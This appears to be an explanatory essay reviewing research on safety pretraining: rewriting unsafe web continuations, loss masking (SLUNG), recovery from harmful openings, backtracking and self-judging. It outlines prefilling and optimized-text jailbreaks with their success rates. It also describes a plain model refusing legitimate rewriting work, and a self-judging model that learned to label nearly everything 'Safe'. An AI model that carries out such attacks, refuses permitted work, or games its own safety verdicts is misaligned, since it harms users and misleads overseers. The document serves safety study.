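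Using a judge from a different developer may also help less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same errors. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another until they accounted for shared errors.

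For quality and factuality, the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored both the training rollouts and the test results. When the group used their own small judge for the quality training instead, the policy model won 72% of its test comparisons rather than 84%. GPT-OSS-120B's judgments may be better for training, and the model trained on them also did slightly better on multiple-choice tests that involve no judge (51.1 against 49.6). But part of the twelve-point gap could come from the model learning the preferences of the judge that later tested it, and these results don't show how much each explanation contributes.

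Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and find which mistakes the judges share. Here, people would label a few hundred RedPajama suffixes, reading each with its prefix. The most useful suffixes to label would be those on which Llama's eight votes split, because the judge's training and validation data included none of them.

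## Writing a safe continuation for an unsafe prefix

After a judge labels the fourth post in the bins thread unsafe, training still needs a safe post to replace it. Paying people to write one for every training sample would be expensive, so Tan and colleagues trained a language model, the rewriter, to do it.

### Training the rewriter

The group started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model that also became their judge. Without further training, it would refuse to rewrite unsafe text, even though the task was to make the text safe. Presumably its post-training had taught it to decline any prompt containing abuse, regardless of the task. These refusals would also have spoiled the data, because the policy model learns to produce whatever the rewriter writes and would have learned, for example, to end a quarrel between neighbours with an AI assistant's apology.

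Tan and colleagues therefore trained the rewriter with GRPO on the 73,080 suffixes that had received eight matching votes. The prompt contains the prefix and the original suffix, with instructions to write a continuation that fits the prefix and improves on the original. The rewriter should correct factual errors and, if the original is unsafe, "reply as safely as possible, while being as helpful/useful as possible". If the original is already good, the rewriter should copy it. The continuation must always be 128 tokens long, with no explanation.

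The prompt doesn't include the safety label, so the rewriter has to infer whether to copy or change the text. If it fails to detect a sneer, it copies the sneer, and the policy model may train on it.

The cut falls at a random point, so the rewriter often has to start in the middle of a sentence. To make the join smooth, the prompt repeats the last five words of the prefix, once before the original suffix and again at the end, where the rewriter starts writing. If the cut falls inside the third post, after "The family at number 14 are lazy", the prompt ends with "at number 14 are lazy", and the rewriter has to supply the next word. The original continues with "pigs". The rewriter could instead write "about their bins, but they cleared everyone's snow last winter". The repeated words probably discourage refusals too, since "at number 14 are lazy I'm sorry, but I can't help" isn't a sentence.

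GRPO needs a score for each attempt, and the group scored safe and unsafe suffixes differently. If p is the prefix, s the original suffix and r the rewriter's version, the reward is

$$R(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } r = s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } r \neq s \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(r, s \mid p) + S(r)\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

The judge votes five times on each question. Q is the share of votes for r over s as a continuation of the prefix, and S is the share of votes that r is safe.

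The reward for safe text is all or nothing, so the rewriter loses as much reward for changing one word as for replacing the whole passage. This keeps ordinary human writing in the training data. Without this rule, the rewriter might rewrite every page in its own tidy style.

The examples below use possible versions of the fourth post to show how the reward for unsafe text works. The values assume a judge that always recognizes an insult and splits its quality votes evenly between equally good texts.

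| Rewrite of the fourth post | Quality | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original insult, unchanged | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A better-written insult | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A refusal that doesn't fit the thread | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A decent post that fits as well as the insult | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A decent post that fits better | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rewriter scores well only if its continuation is both safe and believable as the next post, so a refusal scores no higher than a wittier insult. GRPO makes an attempt more likely when it scores above the other attempts at the same prompt. If all 16 attempts were refusals with the same score, the rewriter would learn nothing from them. The five repeated words may therefore matter most early in training, when they make it more likely that at least one attempt is a real continuation. The safety judge still scores the continuation without the prefix, so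 "Great idea, count me in" could get full marks here too.

### What the overlap figures show

After training, the rewriter's versions of safe suffixes shared about 98% of their tokens with the originals. That average could mean that nearly every 128-token suffix had two or three changed tokens, or that most were copied exactly and the rewriter needlessly replaced a few. The share of exact copies started at about one in ten and was still growing when training stopped after 500 steps. In either case, harmless text that gets past the tag filter comes through nearly unchanged on average.

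The overlap was about 63% on unsafe suffixes. Suppose the fourth post reads, "Pigs are cleaner than that lot. I've lived here for twenty years and never seen such a mess. They should move out." A light edit might read, "The rest of us manage. I've lived here for twenty years and never seen such a mess. They should ask the council for help." This edit keeps 14 of the original 22 words, or 64%. The friendlier reply from the first section, whose writer offers to go round on Thursday, shares only the word "pigs" with the original. The 63% average suggests that the rewriter mostly makes light edits, although common words and punctuation raise the overlap between any two English texts.

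Light edits keep the grumpy human voice of the original, which is probably good for a model that needs to write like a person. But they can also leave harm in place, and overlap with the original doesn't measure whether they have. Changing "somebody" to "nobody" is enough to make "Somebody should slash their tyres" harmless, whereas instructions for making a poison could lose a third of their words and still work.

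Training barely changed the overlap on unsafe text, so plain Llama's rewrites had also shared about 63% of their tokens with the originals. Plain Llama can't have refused most of the time, because refusals share few words with insults, but even occasional refusals would be a nuisance in a training set. The clearest change from training was that the rewriter learned to leave safe text alone.

### Staying in the thread, commenting on it or refusing

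The light edit above and the offer to go round on Thursday both still read as forum posts by a neighbour who is annoyed about the bins, and they turn away from the abuse without remarking on it. A model trained on many such pairs should learn that a hostile opening doesn't require a hostile reply. Most people would want a model to respond this way when a user pastes in a quarrel and asks for the next post.

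Real quarrels often get worse, so a model that has read thousands of rants with decent endings may predict people's behavior poorly. If a forum used it to estimate which threads would need a moderator, the estimates might be too optimistic. Fiction also suffers when a villain's threats give way to good sense. Tan and colleagues raise the case of a film script with bad characters, and suggest training on both safe and unsafe continuations with a marker that switches between them, much like Korbak's good and bad labels. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that with such methods the model still learns to write the risky text, and that an attacker who has its weights may be able to find or manipulate the switch.

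A comment describes the conversation from outside, as in "This began as a fair complaint about bins and has turned into abuse of one family." Training on it would teach the model to recognize hostility and describe it. But nobody in the thread talks like this, so the model would also learn that disapproving commentary can interrupt any document, and it might then insert some in the middle of a novel. The separate marker on Minder's reflections is meant to avoid this.

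On a forum, a comment about the harmful text can also fit the genre, such as "Moderator here. Please stick to the bins. I've removed the remark about number 14." This might be the best ending, since it points out the problem in a voice that readers expect. However, it only works where somebody has that role, and a racist blog post has no moderator.

Commenting is also useful when the genre is harmful. Suppose a page contains a fake message from a bank, and the prefix ends, "To restore access to your account, please reply with your card number". A polite ending in the same genre, such as "and our team will unlock it within the hour", completes the fraud, though it would probably pass a judge that reads only the suffix. A safe ending has to comment on the message instead of continuing it, for example by telling the reader that banks don't ask for card numbers this way.

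A refusal after the third post would read, "I'm sorry, but I can't take part in insulting your neighbours." It is safe, but nobody has asked for insults. Enough examples like this could teach a model to refuse whenever it reads hostile words. If a user then pasted in the thread and asked for help with a polite reply, the model might apologise, much as plain Llama did when Tan's group asked it for a rewrite.

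A refusal works well when the prefix ends with a request to the model, such as "write something that will make the family at number 14 cry". It also fits the genre, because declining is a natural reply in a conversation with an assistant. SafeLM's developers built whole conversations of this kind from the worst web pages.

Tan's rewards favour endings that stay in the genre, because the quality vote penalizes a continuation that doesn't fit. The prompt's wording slightly favours leaving the genre, because "reply" and "helpful" describe an assistant answering somebody, and a neighbour on a forum doesn't have to be helpful.

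### Whether the model also trains on the insult

An unsafe prefix with a safe ending can still teach a model to write insults. The rewrite improves what comes after "lazy pigs", but ordinary next-token training on the whole example also makes "lazy pigs" itself more likely. With m prefix tokens x and n rewrite tokens r, the loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \; - \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(r_j \mid x_{1 \dots m},\, r_{<j})$$

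Setting λ to 1 trains the model on the whole example. Setting it to 0 masks the loss on the prefix, so the model reads the insult but isn't trained to predict it. In a 2,048-token example, the longest that Tan's group used in continued pretraining, a 128-token rewrite would leave room for 1,920 tokens of the original page. With λ at 1, the model would then train on 15 tokens of unsafe web page for every token of the rewrite.

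Tan and colleagues describe the prefix as given and the rewrite as the target, which implies λ = 0. In their main method, the question hardly arises. It is a form of preference training, and when a better continuation a and a worse one b follow the same prefix p, the prefix cancels out:

$$\log \pi_\theta(p, a) - \log \pi_\theta(p, b) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid p) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid p)$$

Even if a developer included the prefix in both texts, training would therefore not directly raise or lower its probability. But neither method removes the model's existing ability to write an insult. In the group's continued-pretraining experiments, the policy model had already trained on ordinary web text, so masking the prefix would only have kept the model from getting more practice at writing such text.

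Wang and colleagues studied masking without rewrites. In their method, SLUNG, a classifier marks risky tokens, and the model trains normally on all the others. They tried two losses for the risky tokens. One is zero, as with λ = 0 above. The other is the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the risky token. This loss is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, so it pushes the token's probability down. With both losses, the risky tokens remain in the model's input, and the model has to use them to predict the harmless text that follows.

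The group tested SLUNG on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose training corpus had already been through strict toxicity filters. They went back to a checkpoint just before the end of pretraining and repeated the last 4 billion tokens, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit threads that had failed those filters. Using a classifier's score for each sentence, they labeled about 34 million tokens definitely toxic and 81 million possibly toxic. The masked version ignored the loss on both sets. The unlikelihood version penalized only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalizing the doubtful ones slightly damaged the model.

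Ordinary training on the Reddit threads produced the model with the most toxic continuations of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. The original OLMo's continuations were the least toxic, but it was worst at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones, as measured by simple classifiers trained on its internal activations. Both SLUNG models distinguished them better than the model with ordinary training, and their continuations were much less toxic. Training on only the harmless sentences from the same threads didn't improve recognition. These results fit what Li's group found with text from 4chan, and they suggest that a model can learn to recognize toxic text without training to write it.

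As a side effect, the unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 17.9 on these posts, compared with 17.1 for the masked model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the penalty pushed the model away from the whole style of Reddit. Masking also degraded less as they added more toxic text, although the toxicity of the model's output still rose gradually. These results come from a single small model that was trained on toxic text only at the very end of pretraining, and the researchers leave training from scratch to future work.

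SLUNG would treat the bins thread differently from Tan's method. It would train on the first two posts as ordinary text but mask "lazy pigs", so the model would see the phrase without being trained to predict it. In the fourth post, it might mask the jibe about pigs but not "I've lived here for twenty years". The model would learn what harmless words tend to come after an insult, but it would get no example of what somebody could have written instead of the pile-on, which the rewrite supplies. The two methods could be combined by using ordinary loss on harmless parts of the prefix, masking the insults, and rewriting the ending. The model would then also learn from the reasonable complaint about the bins.

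A second experiment by Wang's group shows that a model can still learn the facts around masked words. They trained OLMo on short answers about invented authors and masked the authors' names. When asked about the authors, the masked model used a name in 4% of its replies, mostly writing "he" or "she" instead, compared with 34% for a model trained on the names normally. Yet it answered 21% of the questions fully correctly, against 28% for the normally trained model and 3.5% for OLMo before this training. The group hopes to use this for copyrighted books, where a model should know the work without reproducing it. With dangerous knowledge, though, a model that never writes certain words may still have learned a good deal about the things they describe.

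Masking the loss on a single token can matter. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) added an invented "quarantine" token to a training corpus and masked the loss wherever it appeared. It compared the resulting model with one trained on the same data that also learned to predict the token. The two models behaved equally well at first. After further training on risky advice, the masked model was much safer in normal use and kept slightly more of its abilities. The paper describes the mechanism as poorly understood, so it isn't clear whether the result carries over to masked insults.

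### Recovering from a bad start to an answer

In a chatbot, the unsafe prefix may be part of the model's own answer. Suppose a user asks for a note to frighten the family at number 14 into moving, and makes the answer begin, "Sure, here's a note". Someone who runs an open model can supply those words directly, and some commercial services let users write the start of a reply. This is called a prefilling attack. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied why it works in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

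"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was given 330 harmful requests, 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2%. The base model had evidently learned from the web that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Post-training can therefore make a model look safe by making a few opening words more likely, while leaving the rest of a harmful answer almost as probable as before.

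Ordinary training gives a model little practice at recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to recover from.

Qi and colleagues made the missing examples artificially. Each one combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They kept the first k tokens of the harmful answer, put the refusal straight after them, and minimized

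$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Each training example is a triplet of a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal, with the answer cut off after its first k tokens and followed by the refusal. The loss is computed only on the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful part. Half of the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The join is deliberately abrupt, and in one example "I cannot fulfill your request" comes immediately after the first step of a recipe for a bomb. Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained further on 256 of these triplets, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's own original answers to them to preserve its other skills.

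| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supply the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Add an optimized string of text to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sample many answers with altered settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The attacks with optimized text still worked nearly one time in five. On ordinary requests, the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on benign data. Further training on harmful examples could still make it unsafe, though in several cases less so than before.

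Llama-2-7B-Chat could learn from 256 examples, about a thousandth as many as Tan's group used, because it already refused harmful requests and only had to learn that it could do so later in an answer. Tan's group was trying to change how a base model continues any kind of hostile text. The recovery examples also come from harmful requests rather than web pages, so a refusal is always a suitable ending. They don't show a model how to continue the bins thread, where a stranger wrote the insult. Conversely, a model that learned from web pages to write decent forum posts may have little practice at breaking off its own answer.

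### Taking back what the model has written

A refusal in the middle of an answer leaves the harmful opening on the user's screen. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to remove it by producing a special reset token. The software then shows the user only the text after that token. The model can still read the earlier text, which may help it write a safer second attempt.

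To build examples, Zhang and colleagues took unsafe answers from a public collection of rated replies and cut each at random points until a safety classifier labelled the opening unsafe. This taught the model to wait until the text was recognizably unsafe, but not to finish the harmful answer. In supervised training, the model learned to follow such an opening with the reset token and a safe answer. Like Qi's group, they deliberately left the unsafe opening out of the loss.

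This stage alone lowered the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B only slightly, from 5.3% to 4.8% on 1,033 harmful prompts, and the model used the reset token in only 0.2% of its answers. Adding preference training lowered the share to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. The preference pairs taught the model to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. Since both texts begin with the same unsafe words, those words cancel out, as the prefix does in Tan's method.

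After preference training, Llama reset in about half of its answers to the harmful prompts and Gemma in about 60%, sometimes after safe openings. The design of the preference pairs may explain part of this. To discourage needless resets, Zhang and colleagues paired a safe answer with one that began safely, reset and then became unsafe. A model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending in this pair without learning that the reset was unnecessary. The group mentions a pair with two safe endings as another option but didn't try it.

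The resets added about a second before the user saw any useful text and cut the system's output by about 12% on the safety prompts. On ordinary tasks the models almost never reset. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of the delay and lost output while keeping safety similar, but making it much less likely doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can make the same change, so the protection is weaker for models with public weights.

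A reset also can't help with the bins thread, because the model didn't write the first three posts and can't withdraw them. Steering a hostile text in a better direction, as Tan's rewrites do, is the only one of these skills that applies.

Later researchers have made backtracking more precise. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is wasteful when a model has written several good pages and one toxic sentence. Its method has the model go back and replace only the bad part, which resembles the light edits of Tan's rewriter, except that the model corrects its own text as it writes. The training data didn't come from web pages either. One model asked and answered questions, and another marked the violations. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a more efficient version, in which the model names the type of violation and steps back a stated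 distance without repeating the offending passage.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports Qi's claim that the depth of safety training matters. It compares standard preference training with a staged version by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the staged version. The staged models also resisted prefilling attacks better. These results suggest that recovery examples aren't the only way to make safety training reach further into an answer.

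*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) raises the possibility that post-trained models often recognize a harmful answer while writing it but don't act on this. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's activations at those tokens separated harmful answers from harmless ones much more clearly than its activations at the last word it had written, and the separation improved as the answer got longer. If models do recognize harmful answers partway through, a developer may only need to prompt them to check what they have written. This requires a post-trained model, because a base model still learning from forum threads has no assistant's turn to restart.

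## Training on the pairs and what it gained

After training the judge and the rewriter, Tan and colleagues trained the policy model. For each prefix, they could use the original suffix, its rewrite and up to 16 rollouts, which the policy model samples afresh at every training step. They compared several ways of learning from these candidates, and the most successful run didn't use the rewrites.

### Three training objectives

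The paper describes its objectives in words, but they are easy to write as formulas. Let p be the prefix, r the rewrite and π_θ the policy model's probability. Supervised training on the rewrite minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewrite}} = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid p)$$

This makes the policy model more likely to produce the rewrite and requires no judge during training, but the model gets no feedback on how good its own attempts are.

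Reward-filtered training puts several candidates into a set C, has the judge score each one, and trains on the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filtered}} = -\log \pi_\theta(c^+ \mid p), \qquad c^+ = \arg\max_{c \in C} R(c)$$

The reward R adds a safety score to a quality score:

$$R(c) = S(c) + \frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c' \neq c} q(c, c')$$

S(c) is the share of the judge's five votes in which it rates c safe, and q(c, c′) is the share of its votes in which it prefers c to another candidate c′ as a continuation of p.

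Online preference training also uses the candidate with the lowest reward, c⁻. The group chose DPO (direct preference optimization), which in its standard form minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^+ \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c^- \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid p)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_ref is a fixed reference copy of the model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference copy. The loss falls as the model favours c⁺ over c⁻ more strongly than the reference copy does. DPO can learn from text from any source, including the original suffix and the rewrite. GRPO, which trained the judge and the rewriter, learns only from the model's own samples.

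The bins thread shows how the reward ranks candidates. The scores below are invented, for four possible fourth posts.

| Candidate | Safety | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original pile-on | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A clumsier insult, from a rollout | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Has anyone asked them about it?", from a rollout | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| "Bins the bins of bins the", from a rollout | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

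Reward-filtered training would make the question more likely, and DPO would also make the clumsier insult less likely. The nonsense scores higher than the well-written pile-on. When the judge's safety votes are unanimous, this reward always gives a safe candidate at least 1 and an unsafe one at most 1, so quality only separates candidates that are equally safe. Once all the rollouts for a prefix are safe, training on that prefix favors only higher quality.

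### What continued pretraining gained

The policy model was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had been through ordinary pretraining. Tan and colleagues trained it further for 2,000 steps on 64 GPUs. At 256 prefixes per step, this made about two passes over the 257,154 unsafe samples. The main run used DPO, with the original suffix and 16 rollouts as candidates.

For testing, the model wrote one continuation per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token (greedy generation), and GPT-OSS-120B labelled it safe or unsafe. Training on the pairs raised the average safe rate over five tests from 76.9% to 91.1%. Ordinary next-token training on the same unsafe pages instead lowered the rate slightly, to 75.5%, and ordinary training on the cleaner SlimPajama corpus left it almost unchanged, at 77.0%. The gain therefore came from the new objective, not from extra training or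 cleaner text.

It was very uneven across the tests:

| Test | Before | After | Approximate share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama pages with unsafe prefixes | 68.0% | 93.4% | 29% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 88.1% | 96.0% | 29% |
| ToxiGen | 80.1% | 93.1% | 28% |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 85.2% | 88.4% | 7% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 39.5% | 49.0% | 6% |
| Weighted average | 76.9% | 91.1% | |

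The shares in the last column are estimates based on prompt counts that reproduce both averages. By those counts, the RedPajama pages account for just over half of the total gain. They come from the same corpus as the training data and passed the same filter for curse words and blocklisted domains, so they are the easiest test to do well on. If all five tests counted equally, the average would have risen from 72.2% to 84.0%.

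XSTest is the only one of the five that consists of requests to an assistant. Of its 200 requests for help with something harmful, the trained model gave a safe continuation to about 98, up from 79 before training. One would expect this modest gain because the model had practised continuing hostile web pages, and a neighbour's rant needs a different response from a user who asks how to frighten the neighbours into moving. A base model also has no habit of refusing, so it may answer the question or add more questions like it.

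The other half of XSTest contains harmless requests that look harmful, designed to catch over-refusal. Tan's group used them to check whether continuations were safe. Both a helpful answer and a needless refusal would pass that check, so the 88.4% doesn't measure whether the model had become too cautious.

The training didn't damage the model's other abilities. On eight multiple-choice tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the average score rose from 47.6 to 49.1. In direct comparisons, GPT-OSS-120B preferred the trained model's continuations to the original Llama's 73.6% of the time after ordinary prefixes and 77.7% after unsafe ones, where 50% would mean the models were equal.

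Factuality declined. The group measured it with five tests, including TruthfulQA, and trained separately for each goal. In the factuality runs, GPT-OSS-120B compared each rollout with the original suffix and scored it 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. The group added this score to the quality score in place of the safety score.

| Training goal | Safe rate | Factuality | Quality, ordinary prefixes |
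|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 76.9 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Quality | 84.9 | 43.6 | 86.3 |
| Factuality | 85.1 | 57.6 | 84.0 |
| Safety | 91.1 | 38.0 | 73.6 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants both safety and factuality has to reward both. Training for quality also raised the safe rate by eight points, which is surprising because the reward did not explicitly include safety and the training pages came from the cleaner corpus. Perhaps coherent text tends to be less abusive, or perhaps GPT-OSS-120B rates inoffensive text higher even when asked to judge coherence. The explicit safety reward and the unsafe pages may therefore account for less than half of the 14-point gain from safety training.

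### The best run used no rewrites

The group repeated the safety training with different objectives and candidate sets. The quality columns again show the share of comparisons the model won against the original Llama.

| Training method | Safe rate | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 76.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary next-token training | 75.5 | 54.5 | 52.6 |
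| Supervised, on the rewrite | 86.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Supervised, on one rollout, no judge | 99.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| DPO, rewrite over rollout, no judge | 77.7 | 53.6 | 83.1 |
| Reward-filtered, rewrite or one rollout | 85.0 | 49.0 | 51.8 |
| DPO, rewrite and one rollout | 81.9 | 60.2 | 87.2 |
| DPO, suffix and one rollout | 82.5 | 55.7 | 84.7 |
| DPO, 16 rollouts only | 88.9 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| DPO, suffix, rewrite and 16 rollouts | 88.9 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
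| DPO, suffix and 16 rollouts | 91.1 | 73.6 | 77.7 |

The highest safe rate belongs to a broken model. When Tan's group trained the model on one of its own rollouts per prefix, with no judge to reject bad ones, it ended up writing meaningless strings of words or symbols. Its average on the multiple-choice tests fell to 29.5. A little calculus shows why nothing prevented this. If the model samples a continuation c from its own probabilities, the average push on its weights is

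$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid p)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid p) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

On average, training a language model on its own text doesn't push it in any direction. But each step makes one sampled text more likely, including its quirks, and the next sample comes from the changed model. Errors can accumulate because no human text or judge corrects them.

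Supervised training on the rewrites used the least compute of the methods that worked. It raised the safe rate by 9.6 points, about two thirds of the best run's gain, without sampling any rollouts or running a judge during training. But it barely changed quality, which is consistent with the rewriter usually making light edits, since a lightly edited forum post is no better written than the original.

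DPO barely improved safety when it used the rewrite as the better text and a rollout as the worse one, without a judge. Some of those rollouts must have been safe, but DPO trained the model against them anyway. The rewrites also differ from a small model's rollouts in obvious ways, such as fluency, so the model could learn to prefer the rewriter's fluency without learning anything about abuse.

The best run had only the original suffix and 16 rollouts to choose from. Adding the rewrites lowered the safe rate by 2.2 points. With fewer rollouts, however, the rewrites helped:

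| Rollouts per prefix | Safe rate without rewrites | Safe rate with rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| 2 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| 16 | 91.1 | 88.9 |

With rewrites, using one rollout was as safe as using 16, so a rewrite seems to substitute for many rollouts. If a model's only continuation is abusive, the rewrite supplies a decent alternative, whereas a set of 16 will usually include a decent one already. The extra rollouts still improved quality, which rose from 58.1 to 72.5 on ordinary prefixes and from 52.3 to 75.4 on unsafe ones.

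The number of rollouts matters so much because DPO learns about safety only from prefixes where the candidates differ in safety. At the start, 68% of the model's continuations of RedPajama pages were safe. If every rollout had that chance of being safe, 16 rollouts would almost always include both safe and unsafe ones. Once the chance reaches 93%, 16 rollouts would still differ about two thirds of the time, but two would differ only about one time in eight. These are rough estimates, and the real figures will be less extreme because some prefixes are much harder than others.

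The results are also noisy. Without rewrites, going from two rollouts to four lowered the safe rate, and going to eight barely helped (85.4). Two-point differences between single runs may therefore be chance, so they are weak evidence that rewrites do harm. The safer conclusion is that a developer who can run 16 rollouts and a judge doesn't need a rewriter.

A dataset of unsafe prefixes with rewritten endings can train any number of models, and other developers can inspect it for mistakes. But rollouts come from one model at one stage of its training, so each new model needs its own rollouts and a judge to score them.

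### Training from scratch

If harmful behavior is hard to unlearn, starting safety training earlier should help. Tan and colleagues therefore reset the 1.4B model to random weights and trained it for 21,000 steps on RedPajama. They used at most one rollout per prefix and replaced DPO with reward-filtered training.

| Training method, from random weights | Safe rate | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes |
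|---|---|---|---|
| Original suffixes | 85.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Rewrites | 96.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Judge chooses suffix or rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3 | 25.8 |
| Judge chooses rollout or rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4 | 12.1 |

These safe rates are higher than nearly all those in the earlier tables, but the quality scores are very poor. The model trained on original suffixes lost almost 99% of its quality comparisons with the ordinary Llama when continuing ordinary prefixes. It still scored 85.2% on safety, eight points above the ordinary Llama.

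Incoherent text can score as safe because the judge only rates whether the continuation is safe on its own. For example, "Bins the bins of bins the" contains no insults or instructions for a crime, so "safe" is a reasonable label. A model that wrote only commas would probably score close to 100%, so the safe rate is meaningful only for models that can write coherent unsafe text.

The poor quality is due to the small amount of training. At 256 prefixes per step and 128 tokens per suffix, 21,000 steps give the model about 690 million tokens to predict, while developers commonly pretrain finished models on trillions. The group had enough money to demonstrate the method but not to train a competent model.

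Comparing the first two rows is still somewhat useful because both models were about equally incoherent. Rewrites cut the share of unsafe continuations from 14.8% to 3.3%. In models this incoherent, the effect may come mostly from vocabulary, since a model that has rarely had to predict a slur will rarely produce one in a string of nonsense. Learning to avoid slurs is much easier than learning how to reply to an angry neighbour.

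Letting the judge choose between a rollout and the rewrite improved quality most on ordinary prefixes, but the resulting model still won only 32.4% of comparisons against a Llama with ordinary pretraining. The judge mostly picked the rewrite at first, and picked rollouts more often as the model improved. The group had hoped for this schedule, in which the model learns first from good text by others and later from its own best attempts. No one has tested at a realistic scale whether the method would produce a safe and competent model from scratch.

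### Teaching the model to judge its own continuation

In the revised paper, the model also learns to follow a continuation with a few lines of reasoning about it and a verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe". Tan and colleagues call this post-thinking. The user doesn't need to see this text, but software can use the verdict to reject an unsafe continuation and sample another.

The policy model learns to write these comments by copying the judge. The judge assesses each rollout eight times, and the group takes as the target ψ* the assessment closest to the average of the eight. The total loss is

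$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(c^+, c^-) \; - \; \omega \sum_{c} \log \pi_\theta(\psi^*_c \mid p, c)$$

where c runs over two selected rollouts and ω is 5. The first term improves the continuations and the other teaches the model to assess them.

At test time, the model writes eight continuations of each prompt and eight verdicts on each continuation, and the software keeps the continuation with the highest average verdict. This raised the safe rate to 98.2%, from 94.6% for a single greedy continuation from the same model. XSTest's unsafe requests showed the largest rise of any single test, from 69.5% to 88.5%, although they count for only about 6% of the average. Choosing by safety also raised the share of quality comparisons won on ordinary prefixes from 71.3% to 77.9%.

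#### Why the verdicts collapsed

At first the group trained the model to copy the judge's verdicts for every pair of rollouts. As the model grew safer, more pairs contained two safe rollouts, so nearly all the verdicts it had to copy were "Safe". The model could get most of them right by always writing "Safe", and it learned to do roughly that. On a validation set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, it called fewer than 10% of the texts unsafe.

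The fix was to train on verdicts only when one rollout in the pair was safe and the other unsafe. Always writing "Safe" would then be right only half the time, so the model had to attend to the text. On the validation set, its verdicts stayed near an even split between safe and unsafe and were about 86% accurate. In a test with four rollouts per prefix on XSTest's unsafe requests, choosing the best of eight continuations gained 23.5 points over an average one when the verdicts were balanced, but only 11.7 when they were not.

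Tan and colleagues also report that the model's verdict agreed with the judge on about 89% of the rollouts that DPO had chosen, after only 100 steps. This is weak evidence that the model can tell safe text from unsafe text, because more than 95% of those rollouts were safe by then, and a model that always wrote "Safe" would have agreed more often. The 86% on balanced data is much better evidence.

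#### How much self-judging added

Tan and colleagues compare the 94.6% with the 91.1% of the earlier method, a gain of 3.5 points. A detailed table in the appendix gives the earlier method 92.7%, which would make the gain 1.9 points. The two figures don't come from the same setup:

| Method | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
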